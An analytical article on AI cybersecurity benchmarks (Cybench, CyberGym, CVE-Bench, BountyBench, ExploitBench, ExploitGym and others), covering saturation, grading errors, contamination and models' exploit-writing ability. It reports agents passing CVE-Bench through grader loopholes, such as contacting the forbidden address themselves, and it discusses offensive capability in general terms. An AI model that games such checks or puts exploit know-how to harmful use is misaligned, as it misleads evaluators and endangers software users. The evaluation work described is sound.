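The 2024 results are good evidence that tasks that took people longer were also harder for models. Without hints, the agents had some success on 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none on any task above that. The results are weaker evidence that 11 minutes was the limit of the models' ability, because the setup may have contributed to the cutoff. A puzzle that keeps a strong team busy for an hour probably takes more than the 15 steps allowed, and an agent that retains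 only the last three would struggle to finish it.

A first solve time also depends on how many teams entered. Suppose the average team would need ten hours for a task, and a team still working on it always has the same chance of finishing in the next hour. The expected time of the fastest team is then ten hours divided by the number of teams, which is one hour with 10 teams and six minutes with 100. Real solving times do not follow this rule exactly, but the fastest time will generally fall as more teams enter, and it will fall further if the extra teams are good. This makes times from different competitions hard to compare. GPT-4o used the hints to solve a task with a first solve time of 52 minutes, but Zhang and colleagues warned that this task came from a different competition than the 11-minute ones.

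Competition conditions can distort the times in the other direction too. The clock normally starts when the organisers release a task, but teams have many tasks and may not open a given one for hours, and they sleep during contests that last for days. The 25-hour task may therefore have taken much less than 25 hours of work. Several members of a team can also work on one puzzle at once, so even an uninterrupted solve time is not the time one person would need.

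For these reasons, first solve times are better for ranking tasks than for converting a model's score into hours of human work. Anthropic rates the difficulty of its own cyber tasks by roughly estimating how long one person would take, and Britain's AISI rates the tasks in its private CTF suite in hours of human work.

### From 60% to 100%

Anthropic ran Cybench on its models and published the results in their system cards, the reports released with each model. The scores below are averages for a single attempt (pass@1). Several models have more than one score because Anthropic reran them or regraded their results.

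| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards, early 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview card, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 90% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | 100% |

None of these scores covers all 40 tasks. Anthropic ran 39 of them for Opus 4.5, then 37 for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, citing problems with infrastructure and time. It ran 35 for Mythos Preview.

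Anthropic has published different scores for Opus 4.6 in two system cards. In February 2026 it reported 93% on pass@1 and 100% on pass@30. In April it revised its older scores after discovering that its grader had marked some successful submissions as wrong, which raised Opus 4.6 to 100% on pass@1. Secondary accounts give different figures, both correct, because they draw on different cards. AI World gives the February pass@30 score as about 100%, while *Cybench*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview results, lists the revised pass@1 score of 100%.

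The April test also had two fewer tasks, which can explain only part of the increase. Even if Opus 4.6 had almost never solved those two tasks, removing them would raise its average only from 93% to about 98%. Assuming that Anthropic used the same attempts, at least part of the rest must come from the corrected grading. Opus 4.6 had therefore already reached the ceiling on the remaining 35 tasks in February, even though its score at the time seemed to leave later models room to improve by seven points.

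Opus 4.5 has three published Cybench scores, ranging from 79% to 89%, although the model did not change. That ten-point spread is almost as large as the 11 points between its highest score and a perfect one, so comparing scores from different system cards can easily mislead. Several governments have varied the benchmark's settings in a joint exercise to see how much the scores change.

The system cards do not name the five tasks missing from the April test, so it is unclear whether the 25-hour task was among them. Even if Mythos Preview had failed all five, it would have solved 35 of 40, or 87.5%.

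Some of the rise since 2024 also comes from a better test setup. Anthropic's agents had a code editor and could run several terminal sessions at once, while Zhang and colleagues limited theirs to 15 steps and a very short memory. Nobody seems to have rerun the 2024 models in the newer setup, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump from 17.5% to 60% came from the models themselves. The later rise from 60% to 93% is more informative because both scores come from one company's testing and appear in the same system card.

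### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in February 2026, 18 months after its release. The Opus 4.6 system card calls the saturation expected given the trend, and predicts similarly quick gains on other cyber benchmarks. In April, Anthropic called Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". By then Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of the company's CTF-style tests, including unpublished ones, and Anthropic was considering whether to stop reporting results on them.

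Anthropic had already shifted its focus to testing whether models can find and exploit flaws in real software. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, no longer included Cybench. It covered four other cyber tests: ExploitBench, CyberGym, a test on exploiting the Firefox browser, and one based on the open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz.

### How little 40 tasks can show

Even without grading errors, Cybench would have stopped separating strong models before they reached 100%. Each of its 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so a model that solves 38 of them scores 95%. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar puzzles, the standard error of that score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 40), or about 3.4 points.

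The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times the standard error for one model, or about 4.9 points. The gap would have to be nearly 10 points before we could comfortably rule out luck, and only 5 points remain above a score of 95%.

This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because both models attempt the same tasks and we can compare them task by task. Even so, a perfect model would beat the 95% model on only two tasks, which is very little evidence that it is better, since two coin flips come up the same way half the time.

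Anthropic ran most of its models 30 times on each task, so we can be fairly sure how often a model solves these particular puzzles, but we don't learn much more about how it would do on new ones. If a model always solves the same 38 tasks and always fails the other two, 30 runs give the same 95% as one run. Only more tasks would improve the estimate for new puzzles, and Anthropic was using fewer each time. With 35 tasks, each is worth almost 2.9 percentage points of the score.

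### How close the puzzles are to real work

Zhang and colleagues argue that well-chosen CTF tasks are good proxies for real hacking, and some of their tasks involve flaws previously found in real software. They acknowledge that a CTF task usually tests a single skill, while a real attack may require combining several flaws.

The puzzles are easier than real work in other ways. Every task has a solution, so an agent that gets stuck has good reason to keep trying, while a security researcher has to decide when to give up. The MOTP agent also had only eight files to read, and nobody was watching the server for intruders.

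Success is also unusually easy for an agent to recognize, because a flag is a distinctive string. Cybench's grader even awards the point if the flag appears in a command's output but the agent never submits it. In real security work, it can be hard to tell whether a crash matters or whether an apparent flaw is harmless.

The public write-ups are a bigger problem for interpreting recent scores. The four competitions published detailed solutions, and Zhang and colleagues also released their code and data, explaining on the Cybench website that their testing had revealed no significant risks and that other researchers could use the benchmark to track progress. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on public web pages from as late as May 2025, nine months after that release.

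A model might have memorised a method, or even a flag, since the Cybench paper prints the flag for MOTP. Evaluators can easily change the flags, but that does not help if the model has memorised the method. Anthropic checked its SWE-bench Verified results for memorised solutions, but the Cybench sections of its system cards mention no such check. Contamination could therefore account for some of the rise, but is unlikely to account for most of it, because the same models also did well on Anthropic's unpublished tasks.

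Results on those unpublished tasks also show that harder puzzles could still challenge Opus 4.6, the best model in February 2026, when it saturated Cybench. Anthropic's full CTF suite combines Cybench with custom tasks intended to be much harder than public ones. In 30 attempts at each task, Opus 4.6 never solved two of the 18 cryptography tasks and two of the seven exploitation tasks. All four must have been custom tasks, since it solved every Cybench task at least once. By April 2026, few of Anthropic's custom tasks still challenged the best model.

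### DeepRed: a low score in the same month

In April 2026, the same month Anthropic reported 100% on Cybench, a team at Delft University of Technology published DeepRed, a CTF benchmark of ten challenges. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the ten commercially available models tested completed 35% of the checkpoints on average.

Each DeepRed challenge is a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent works from a second machine and starts with little more than the target's network address. It has to find out what the target is running, get in, and usually gain full control. In a Cybench task like MOTP, by contrast, the agent has the target's code from the start. DeepRed agents can search the web, but the software filters out known write-ups and direct references to the flag.

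Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose challenges of low to moderate difficulty because they expected agents to struggle. In early tests no agent obtained the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so they set aside 20 harder machines for later. The agents did best on common types of challenge and worst when they had to look in unusual places or keep adapting over a long attempt.

DeepRed gives agents partial credit for reaching checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold, which its designers took from public write-ups. The agent never sees the checkpoints, so its score reflects what it did without hints, which is an advantage over Cybench's subtasks. After each run, one language model summarises the record and another judges which checkpoints the agent reached. The designers compared these judgements with those of human raters.

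A model's checkpoint score can be much higher than the share of challenges it solves. In the 2024 Cybench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 43.9% of the subtask questions but found only 17.5% of the flags in unguided runs. Similarly, a model could score 35% on DeepRed's checkpoints without fully solving a single machine.

The choice of models probably explains much of the contrast with Anthropic's results. To keep costs down, Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, which tends to rule out the strongest models. Mythos Preview was unavailable regardless of price because Anthropic had restricted access to it.

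Weaker models still score poorly on Cybench. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, each solved between 17% and 27% of Cybench's 40 tasks, even with ten attempts per task. The report presents this as a sign of the limits of frontier models in general, but Opus 4.5 had already scored about 80% with a single attempt. Refusals may also explain some of the gap, since gpt-oss-120b sometimes offered general advice instead of trying to solve the task.

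No DeepRed scores seem to have been published for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview or any later model. The 35% result is therefore weak evidence that the best agents still cannot compromise whole machines. A much better test would use the same ten machines and one of the models that saturated Cybench.

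## CyberGym, CVE-Bench and BountyBench: known flaws in real software

Nobody planted the flaws in these benchmarks. Programmers introduced them by accident into software that people used, and someone later found and reported them.

Real software is usually far larger than a Cybench puzzle and is written for users rather than contestants. It also contains no flag, so the designers need another way to tell whether the agent succeeded. CyberGym checks for a crash, CVE-Bench for signs of a break-in, and BountyBench for an attack that stops working once the flaw is repaired.

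### CyberGym: crashing the old version but not the new one

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. All come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until one causes a failure. OSS-Fuzz saves that input and keeps checking the program until the developers have repaired it. Every task therefore comes with a flawed version of the program, a repaired version and an input that triggers the flaw, so Wang and colleagues could build most of the benchmark automatically.

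The agent gets the flawed program, its source code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test and revise inputs on the flawed version. The grader then runs the agent's input on both the flawed version and a repaired one. Both contain sanitizers, which are extra checks that force a crash when the program misuses memory. The agent succeeds only if its input crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one.

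If both versions crash, the agent has usually hit a different flaw, but sometimes it has triggered the right one and the developers' repair was incomplete. Wang and colleagues found 18 such cases and replaced the repaired versions with later ones that fully fixed the flaw.

CyberGym relies on sanitizers, so it mainly covers memory errors in C and C++ programs. These errors make up over 70% of high-severity flaws in reports by Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. But CyberGym can't test for flaws such as a website showing one customer's files to another, which involve no misuse of memory.

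Nobody timed humans on the individual tasks. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that experts take about five hours on average to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, but that average doesn't show which tasks are harder. They instead estimate difficulty from the length of the input that OSS-Fuzz found, because a program that needs a long input usually has stricter format requirements. The two models they analysed this way solved only around 10% of the tasks with inputs over 100 bytes, which make up 65.7% of the benchmark.

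### From 22% to 86%

At release, CyberGym was hard for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full test, at 17.9%. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Three models trained specifically for SWE-bench solved at most 2.0%, so skill at repairing ordinary bugs did not carry over to triggering security flaws.

Scores for Anthropic's models then rose from 51% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 67% (Opus 4.6) and 83% (Mythos Preview), according to hugobowne's *CyberGym*, an unofficial summary of the results. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI released only to verified defenders. Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

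CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a score of 85% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, much smaller than on Cybench. GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead of 1.8 points over Mythos 5 could still be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. Differences in testing can also change a score by more than the gaps between these models. Opus 4.6, for example, has a published score of 67% and a later one of 74%.

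### Why Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats 95% as the maximum CyberGym score because it found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. On that basis, a model that scores 86% has about 9 points left to gain rather than 14. CyberGym's own quality check produced a similar figure. GPT-4.1 filtered out uninformative descriptions, and people who reviewed 300 of its decisions found the filter 96% precise.

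Epoch AI suspects that even 95% is too high, because the prompt does not make clear that only the named flaw counts. An agent that crashes the program through a different flaw may reasonably treat the task as finished, but it gets no credit. Anthropic has reported that frontier models crash the program in over 95% of tasks when a crash through any flaw counts. If that holds for Mythos 5, it crashed the program through the wrong flaw in about 170 tasks.

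The strict rule is sensible, because someone checking a bug report needs to reproduce the reported bug and not another one, but the agent may not know the rule. Rerunning the test with a clearer prompt would show how many of these failures are misunderstandings. Until then, the highest achievable score under the present prompt could be anywhere from the high 80s to 95%, and the best scores are already close to the bottom of that range.

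*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which CyberGym's creators helped to build, is a broader test than CyberGym. It evaluates agents on finding a flaw, producing a proof of concept and repairing the code, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

### CVE-Bench: eight ways to succeed

Looking for crashes works poorly on web applications, where many flaws let an attacker in without breaking anything. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, instead define eight outcomes that would harm a site or its users. The agent succeeds if it achieves any one of them:

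- making the site stop responding
- reading files on the server
- creating a file on the server
- reading a protected table in the database
- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- giving an ordinary user higher privileges
- making the server contact a forbidden address

The 40 applications in CVE-Bench include online shops, mail servers and tools for running AI models. Each contains a flaw from the US government's National Vulnerability Database with a critical severity rating, meaning at least 9 out of 10. The rating goes up when a flaw is easy to exploit, so choosing critical flaws partly means choosing easy ones. OpenAI's security experts consider the benchmark's flaws relatively straightforward.

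Unlike CyberGym, CVE-Bench does not require the agent to use a particular flaw. In a payroll application, one agent got in through a weakness in the login page that was easier to find than the flaw on which Zhu and colleagues had based the task. CVE-Bench counted this as a success. This is realistic, since real attackers can use any flaw that works, but it means that a success doesn't prove the agent found the listed flaw.

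Zhu and colleagues ran every agent with and without the database's description of the flaw. Published accounts disagree on how much the description helped. The paper's results section reports that agents using GPT-4o, given five attempts, exploited up to 13% of the applications without the description and 25% with it. Yan and *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper that collects results on the benchmark, both give 10% without it and 12.5% with it, or four and five of the 40 applications.

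The benefit may be small partly because a description can also mislead. AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, did better without one. Zhu and colleagues found from its transcripts that, without a description, it was free to look for easier flaws than the one described.

### Grading faults and OpenAI's 90%

The eight outcomes were difficult to grade. A July 2025 audit found that one grader gave credit for a database attack whenever a particular command appeared in the log, even if the database had never run it. According to *CyberEvolver*, the auditors estimated that this could overstate performance by 32.5%. In another type of task, agents could pass by contacting the forbidden address themselves instead of making the server do it. Success rates fell by 10% after the auditors blocked this.

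Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench corrected these faults, but *CyberEvolver* found another in the WordPress tasks. The grader could record the site's initial state before WordPress had finished setting up, in which case it counted WordPress's own changes to the database as a successful attack.

OpenAI still uses version 1.0. Its GPT-5.3-Codex model scored 90% in February 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models do slightly better than earlier generations. These scores cover 34 of the 40 applications, because OpenAI had trouble getting the rest to run. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed on the other six, its score would have been 76.5%.

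OpenAI's setup is otherwise demanding, since the agent gets neither the description nor the application's source code, and the score is an average over single attempts. The system card mentions no correction to the graders, so some of the successes may be false. But even if the faults inflated the score by as much as the auditors estimated, most of the rise from 10% would remain. Now that the score has reached 90% on 34 tasks, CVE-Bench can do little to distinguish OpenAI's models from each other.

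### BountyBench: one flaw, three jobs

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw has three tasks: finding, exploiting and repairing it. Andy Zhang led the work on both BountyBench and Cybench.

- In Detect, the agent gets the system without any hint and has to write an exploit for a flaw in it.
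- In Exploit, the agent gets the full report on one flaw and has to show that it can use it.
- In Patch, the agent gets details of one flaw and has to change the code so that the designers' exploit no longer works and the system's own checks still pass.

Detect is the hardest to grade because the agent chooses its own target. The grader runs the agent's exploit on the current system and then on copies of it, each with one known flaw repaired. If the exploit fails on one of these copies, it must depend on the flaw repaired there, and the agent passes. The agent also passes if its exploit visibly damages the system, for example by taking down its server. But an agent that finds a real flaw missing from the benchmark designers' list may get no credit.

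One BountyBench task uses Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. Lunary's code never checked who owned a project, so any user could delete another organisation's projects. CyberGym could not have included this flaw because exploiting it doesn't cause a crash. The exploit works on the original code and fails once the benchmark's designers add the ownership check.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents in 2025 and allowed each up to three attempts per task. The table gives results for six of them.

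| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom scaffold with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom scaffold with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The best agent detected only five of the 40 flaws, though all these models are now much weaker than the best available. OpenAI Codex and Claude Code were much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. This would help defenders if it held generally, but it comes at least partly from the scaffold, since o3 repaired 90% of the flaws with Codex and only 35% with the custom scaffold. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the file-editing tools in the coding products help with repairs but not with exploits.

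### What money measures

BountyBench also adds up the bounties for the flaws an agent detects or repairs. It gives Exploit tasks no dollar value, because bounty programmes pay for reports and repairs.

The agents detected too few flaws to show whether bounties track difficulty. If they do, only the best agents should find the flaws with larger bounties. Dollar totals also depend heavily on which flaws an agent happens to find. Claude Code and Codex with o4-mini each detected two flaws, but Claude Code's were worth $1,350 and Codex's $2,400. The best agent detected five, worth $3,720. An agent that found only the $30,485 flaw would have earned about eight times as much.

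Repair totals are similarly uneven. With the custom scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 24 flaws worth $11,285, while GPT-4.1 repaired 20 worth $4,420. A few high-value flaws evidently account for much of the difference. The $69,508 in repairs that Zhang and colleagues report is the sum for all eight agents, and it counts a flaw once for each agent that repaired it. No single agent's repairs were worth more than $14,422.

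SCONE-Bench, the smart-contract test, measures how much money a thief could take rather than what a company paid for a report. The ten models in its first evaluation together stole a simulated $550 million from 207 of the 405 contracts, or about $2.7 million per exploited contract. Yan reports that Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 more recent contracts for $3.7 million, or less than $0.3 million each. GPT-5 took $2.1 million from the same set. The recent contracts may have held less money than the earlier ones.

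SCONE-Bench may also have reached its ceiling, at least in the share of contracts exploited. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 100%, based on a remark that the model had exploited "every vulnerability tested". The remark is weak evidence because it does not give the number of contracts or attempts. If the figure is right, simulated losses could still distinguish between the best models for a while, because an agent passes a task by gaining 0.1 Ether even if it leaves most of the money behind.

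Dollar totals are useful for judging how much damage an agent could do, or how much it could earn by reporting flaws, but solving times measure difficulty better.

### Repairing flaws without breaking the software

A repair is harder to grade than an attack because one working exploit is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but the flaw may remain after an exploit fails. BountyBench tests each repair against a single exploit, so a patch can pass by blocking that exploit even if another would still work. The designers' checks may also miss damage that the patch causes elsewhere in the program. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose adding more exploits and checks.

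The more recent *CyberBench*, from Vals AI, checks repairs more thoroughly. It has 60 tasks on triggering flaws and 56 on repairing them, all drawn from OSS-Fuzz and more recent than CyberGym's original set. For a repair, the agent gets the source code, an input that causes the crash and the crash report. The grader rebuilds the program and checks that the input no longer causes the crash. It then runs inputs the agent has not seen and compares the program's behaviour with that of the maintainers' repaired version.

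The hidden inputs should catch an agent that stops the crash by disabling a feature, but they don't ensure that maintainers would choose the agent's repair. For OpenSC, a smart-card library, three models passed with small changes near the point of failure, while the maintainers had made a broader repair. METR found a similar gap between passing the tests and meeting maintainers' standards on SWE-bench Verified.

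On 5 November 2026, a model called Wonder led CyberBench with 80.36% across both kinds of task, ahead of GPT-6 Sol at 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon at 77.86%. CyberBench has only 116 tasks, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the order of the leading models could easily be due to chance.

The lower scores in the table partly reflect refusals rather than lack of skill, because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36%, but 74.58% in a configuration marked "CVP", apparently for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security workers access with fewer restrictions. GPT-6 Astra came second on FrontierCode 2.0 but scored 41.07% here, below the smaller GPT-6 Luna at 76.25%. Astra's attempts lasted about four minutes on average, compared with 16 for Luna, so it probably refused many of the tasks.

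Endor Labs, a security company, runs another test of repairs on real code, with much lower scores. Claude Fable 5, working in Claude Code, wrote working code in 59.8% of tasks but secure code in only 19.0%. If all the secure patches also worked, about two thirds of the working patches left the software vulnerable. Endor Labs sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the gap is a good reason to be cautious about repair scores based mainly on a program's ordinary tests.

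### Public flaws and training data

Reported and repaired flaws leave a public record, often including the repair, which a model could have memorised in training. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in four models by comparing each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older tasks and 12.5% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older tasks and 5.6% of the newer ones. None of the four models showed a statistically significant difference.

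This is reassuring about Claude 3.7 Sonnet but is weaker evidence about GPT-4.1, which solved only eight of the 142 newer tasks. With so few successes, memorisation could have raised its score on the older tasks considerably without making the difference between older and newer tasks statistically significant. The comparison is also impossible for many current models because their training data extends past April 2025, the date of CyberGym's newest flaws. Claude Opus 4.6's training data, for example, runs to May 2025.

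BountyBench offers some evidence from its hardest task, where agents detected flaws worth $9,700. Flaws worth $7,920 of that total became public after the training cutoff of the model that detected them, so most of the detections by value were not recalled from a published report.

Contamination is a risk with competition puzzles as well as real software, since both have public solutions. Real software has the advantage that people keep finding flaws in it, so designers can replace old tasks with new ones, as Vals AI did. The best models score nearly 80% on these newer flaws, which suggests that memorisation does not explain most of their success on CyberGym. Some of the newer flaws may also be in the latest models' training data, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

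### Knowing what to look for

CyberGym's standard setting gives the agent a description of the flaw, which most people searching for flaws don't have. Without that description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.4% to 3.5%. In BountyBench, telling agents which general class of weakness to look for raised the value of the flaws they detected from $9,700 to $18,705.

The hint is sometimes realistic. Companies have to check the reports they receive, and attackers study published descriptions of flaws to target systems whose owners have not yet updated them. A high CyberGym score is therefore good evidence that a model can help with either job, but weaker evidence that it could find the same flaws without the hint.

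CyberBench and OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench both withhold the description of the flaw, and the best models now do well on them. But a search that stops at the first success doesn't show how many false alarms the agents would raise in code without flaws. Wang and colleagues went further and ran agents on current software, where the agents found previously unknown flaws.

### A crash is not an exploit

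CyberGym tests only whether an agent can cause a crash, and many crashes give an attacker no way to read private data or run commands. In OpenAI's research on widely used software, a crash counts only as a lead until the agent proves that it affects security.

CVE-Bench and BountyBench come closer to a real attack because the agent must do something harmful, such as reading a protected table or deleting another user's project. But CVE-Bench's flaws are fairly easy to exploit, and both benchmarks largely avoid the protections that make memory errors hard to exploit. On ExploitBench, which starts from known browser flaws, Anthropic found that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress towards a working exploit. Two models with nearly the same CyberGym score could therefore differ greatly in how much damage they can do.

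## ExploitBench and ExploitGym: from a crash to a working exploit

By April 2026, the best models could routinely trigger known flaws, as the CyberGym scores showed. Anthropic was more worried about what Claude Mythos Preview could do after triggering a flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure this well. Anthropic had therefore had the model find new flaws in real software and write exploits for them. Such demonstrations show what one model can do, but they are hard to use for comparing models.

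Two university-led benchmarks filled this gap in May. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in a single well-defended program and records how far the agent gets with each. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws from many programs and records only whether the agent succeeds. Both give the agent a known flaw, so neither tests whether it can find flaws itself.

### ExploitBench: 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine

V8 is the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Because it runs untrusted code on billions of devices, Google has given it strong defences. One of these, the V8 sandbox, isolates the memory that holds a page's data so that an attacker who corrupts that data can't reach the rest of the program.

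*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 V8 flaws dating from 2024 or later, with the normal defences left on. The agent gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the developers' fix, but no proof of concept. It is therefore a one-day test, with the fix as a strong hint. Full control of V8 falls short of full control of the computer, and Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over one browser tab.

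Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers. From easiest to hardest, the agent has to:

- run the part of V8 that contains the flaw (2 capabilities)
- trigger the flaw (3)
- gain control over memory inside the sandbox (4)
- gain access to memory outside the sandbox (5)
- take control of the program and run code of its own choosing (2)

The last of the 16 capabilities is full code execution. Automatic checks determine whether the agent has reached each one, with no human or model as judge. For the harder tiers, the agent has to succeed three times under varied conditions, so an exploit that works only some of the time may get no credit, although a real attacker might still find it useful.

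Nobody timed humans on these tasks, and Google's bounty can't rank them by difficulty because it is the same for each. Expert opinion has not been a reliable guide either. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which experienced researchers expected much less from a flaw than Mythos Preview achieved with it. For one flaw, Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had discussed a possible plan and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, although nobody had published it.

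### Mythos Preview and eight public models

Lee and Brumley tested nine models under up to three conditions. In the main condition, every model ran in the same simple scaffold for at most 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. In the second, the scaffold also sent the model messages: a request for a submission after 50 turns without one, a warning when three quarters of the turns had been used, and encouragement to continue if it stopped early. The third condition tested only GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex.

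Each model had three attempts at each flaw in each condition. The table shows results for the main condition and counts a flaw towards a tier if the model reached at least one of that tier's capabilities on any attempt.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Memory inside the sandbox | Memory outside the sandbox | Full code execution | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
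| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, while the eight public models achieved it on none. Among the public models, GPT-5.5 came closest. It missed only the final capability on one flaw, and completed that exploit when run in Codex. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported that only one model besides Mythos Preview had fully exploited any flaws on the public leaderboard. That model had exploited two, again only with a vendor's scaffold.

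Codex also cut GPT-5.5's average cost per attempt from $51 to $10. But it added only one full exploit, while Mythos Preview produced 18 with the simple scaffold. The scaffold mattered far more in MHBench.

The figure of 18 flaws, or 44%, counts a flaw if any of three attempts succeeded. On the median flaw among the 18, Mythos Preview succeeded in two of the three attempts, so its single-attempt success rate across all the flaws must be between about 23% and 36%. In further attempts with coaching, the model fully exploited 16 flaws, and Cheng and colleagues report that this raised the total across both conditions to 21.

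Coaching had mixed effects on the other models. GPT-5.5 gained control over memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws with coaching, up from 13 without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, but technical failures that cut attempts short also became about three times as common, so the coaching itself may not have caused the drop.

Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models lacked ability rather than turns, because their failed attempts ended at widely varying points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. The coaching results only partly support this. GPT-5.5's nine extra flaws suggest that it had often stopped too early, but even with encouragement it got outside the sandbox on only one flaw.

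### Partial credit and the Kimi K3 assessment

Under pass-or-fail scoring, all eight public models would have scored zero in the main condition. Partial credit reveals wide differences between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control over memory on 16 flaws, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely even triggered one.

Epoch AI explains that the usual summary score is the average share of the 16 capabilities that the agent reaches. All capabilities count equally, although the later ones are much harder. A model that reached everything in the first three tiers on every flaw would score 9 out of 16, or 56%, without ever getting past the sandbox. Even a score of 94% would be possible without full code execution, if the model missed only the last capability each time.

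The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without producing a single full exploit. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model on cyber tasks, scored 24%, and the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes, came out on 23 July.

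Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. If a full exploit earns all 16 capabilities, those 20 flaws account for 49 of the leading models' 76 percentage points, and partial progress on the remaining flaws accounts for the other 27.

Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 is good evidence that it rarely writes such exploits, but does not prove that it can't. A model that succeeded on 7% of similar flaws would have about a 5% chance of failing on all 41.

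The way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The models ranked in the same order on the institutes' only other test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

The institutes tested the US models with safeguards turned off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits. The difference in what ordinary users can get from these models is therefore probably smaller than the difference in their scores.

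### ExploitGym: 898 flaws, pass or fail

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 520 tasks from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Many of the ordinary programs come from CyberGym, which Zhun Wang also led.

In ExploitGym, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept, but normally not the patch. ExploitBench's agents get the patch but no proof of concept. To succeed, an ExploitGym agent has to retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it used the intended flaw.

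Each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each task. The models ran in their vendors' recommended scaffolds, except GLM-5.1, which ran in Claude Code. For the main results, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences in the target software. The last column of the table shows how many of the successes the models could repeat with the defences on.

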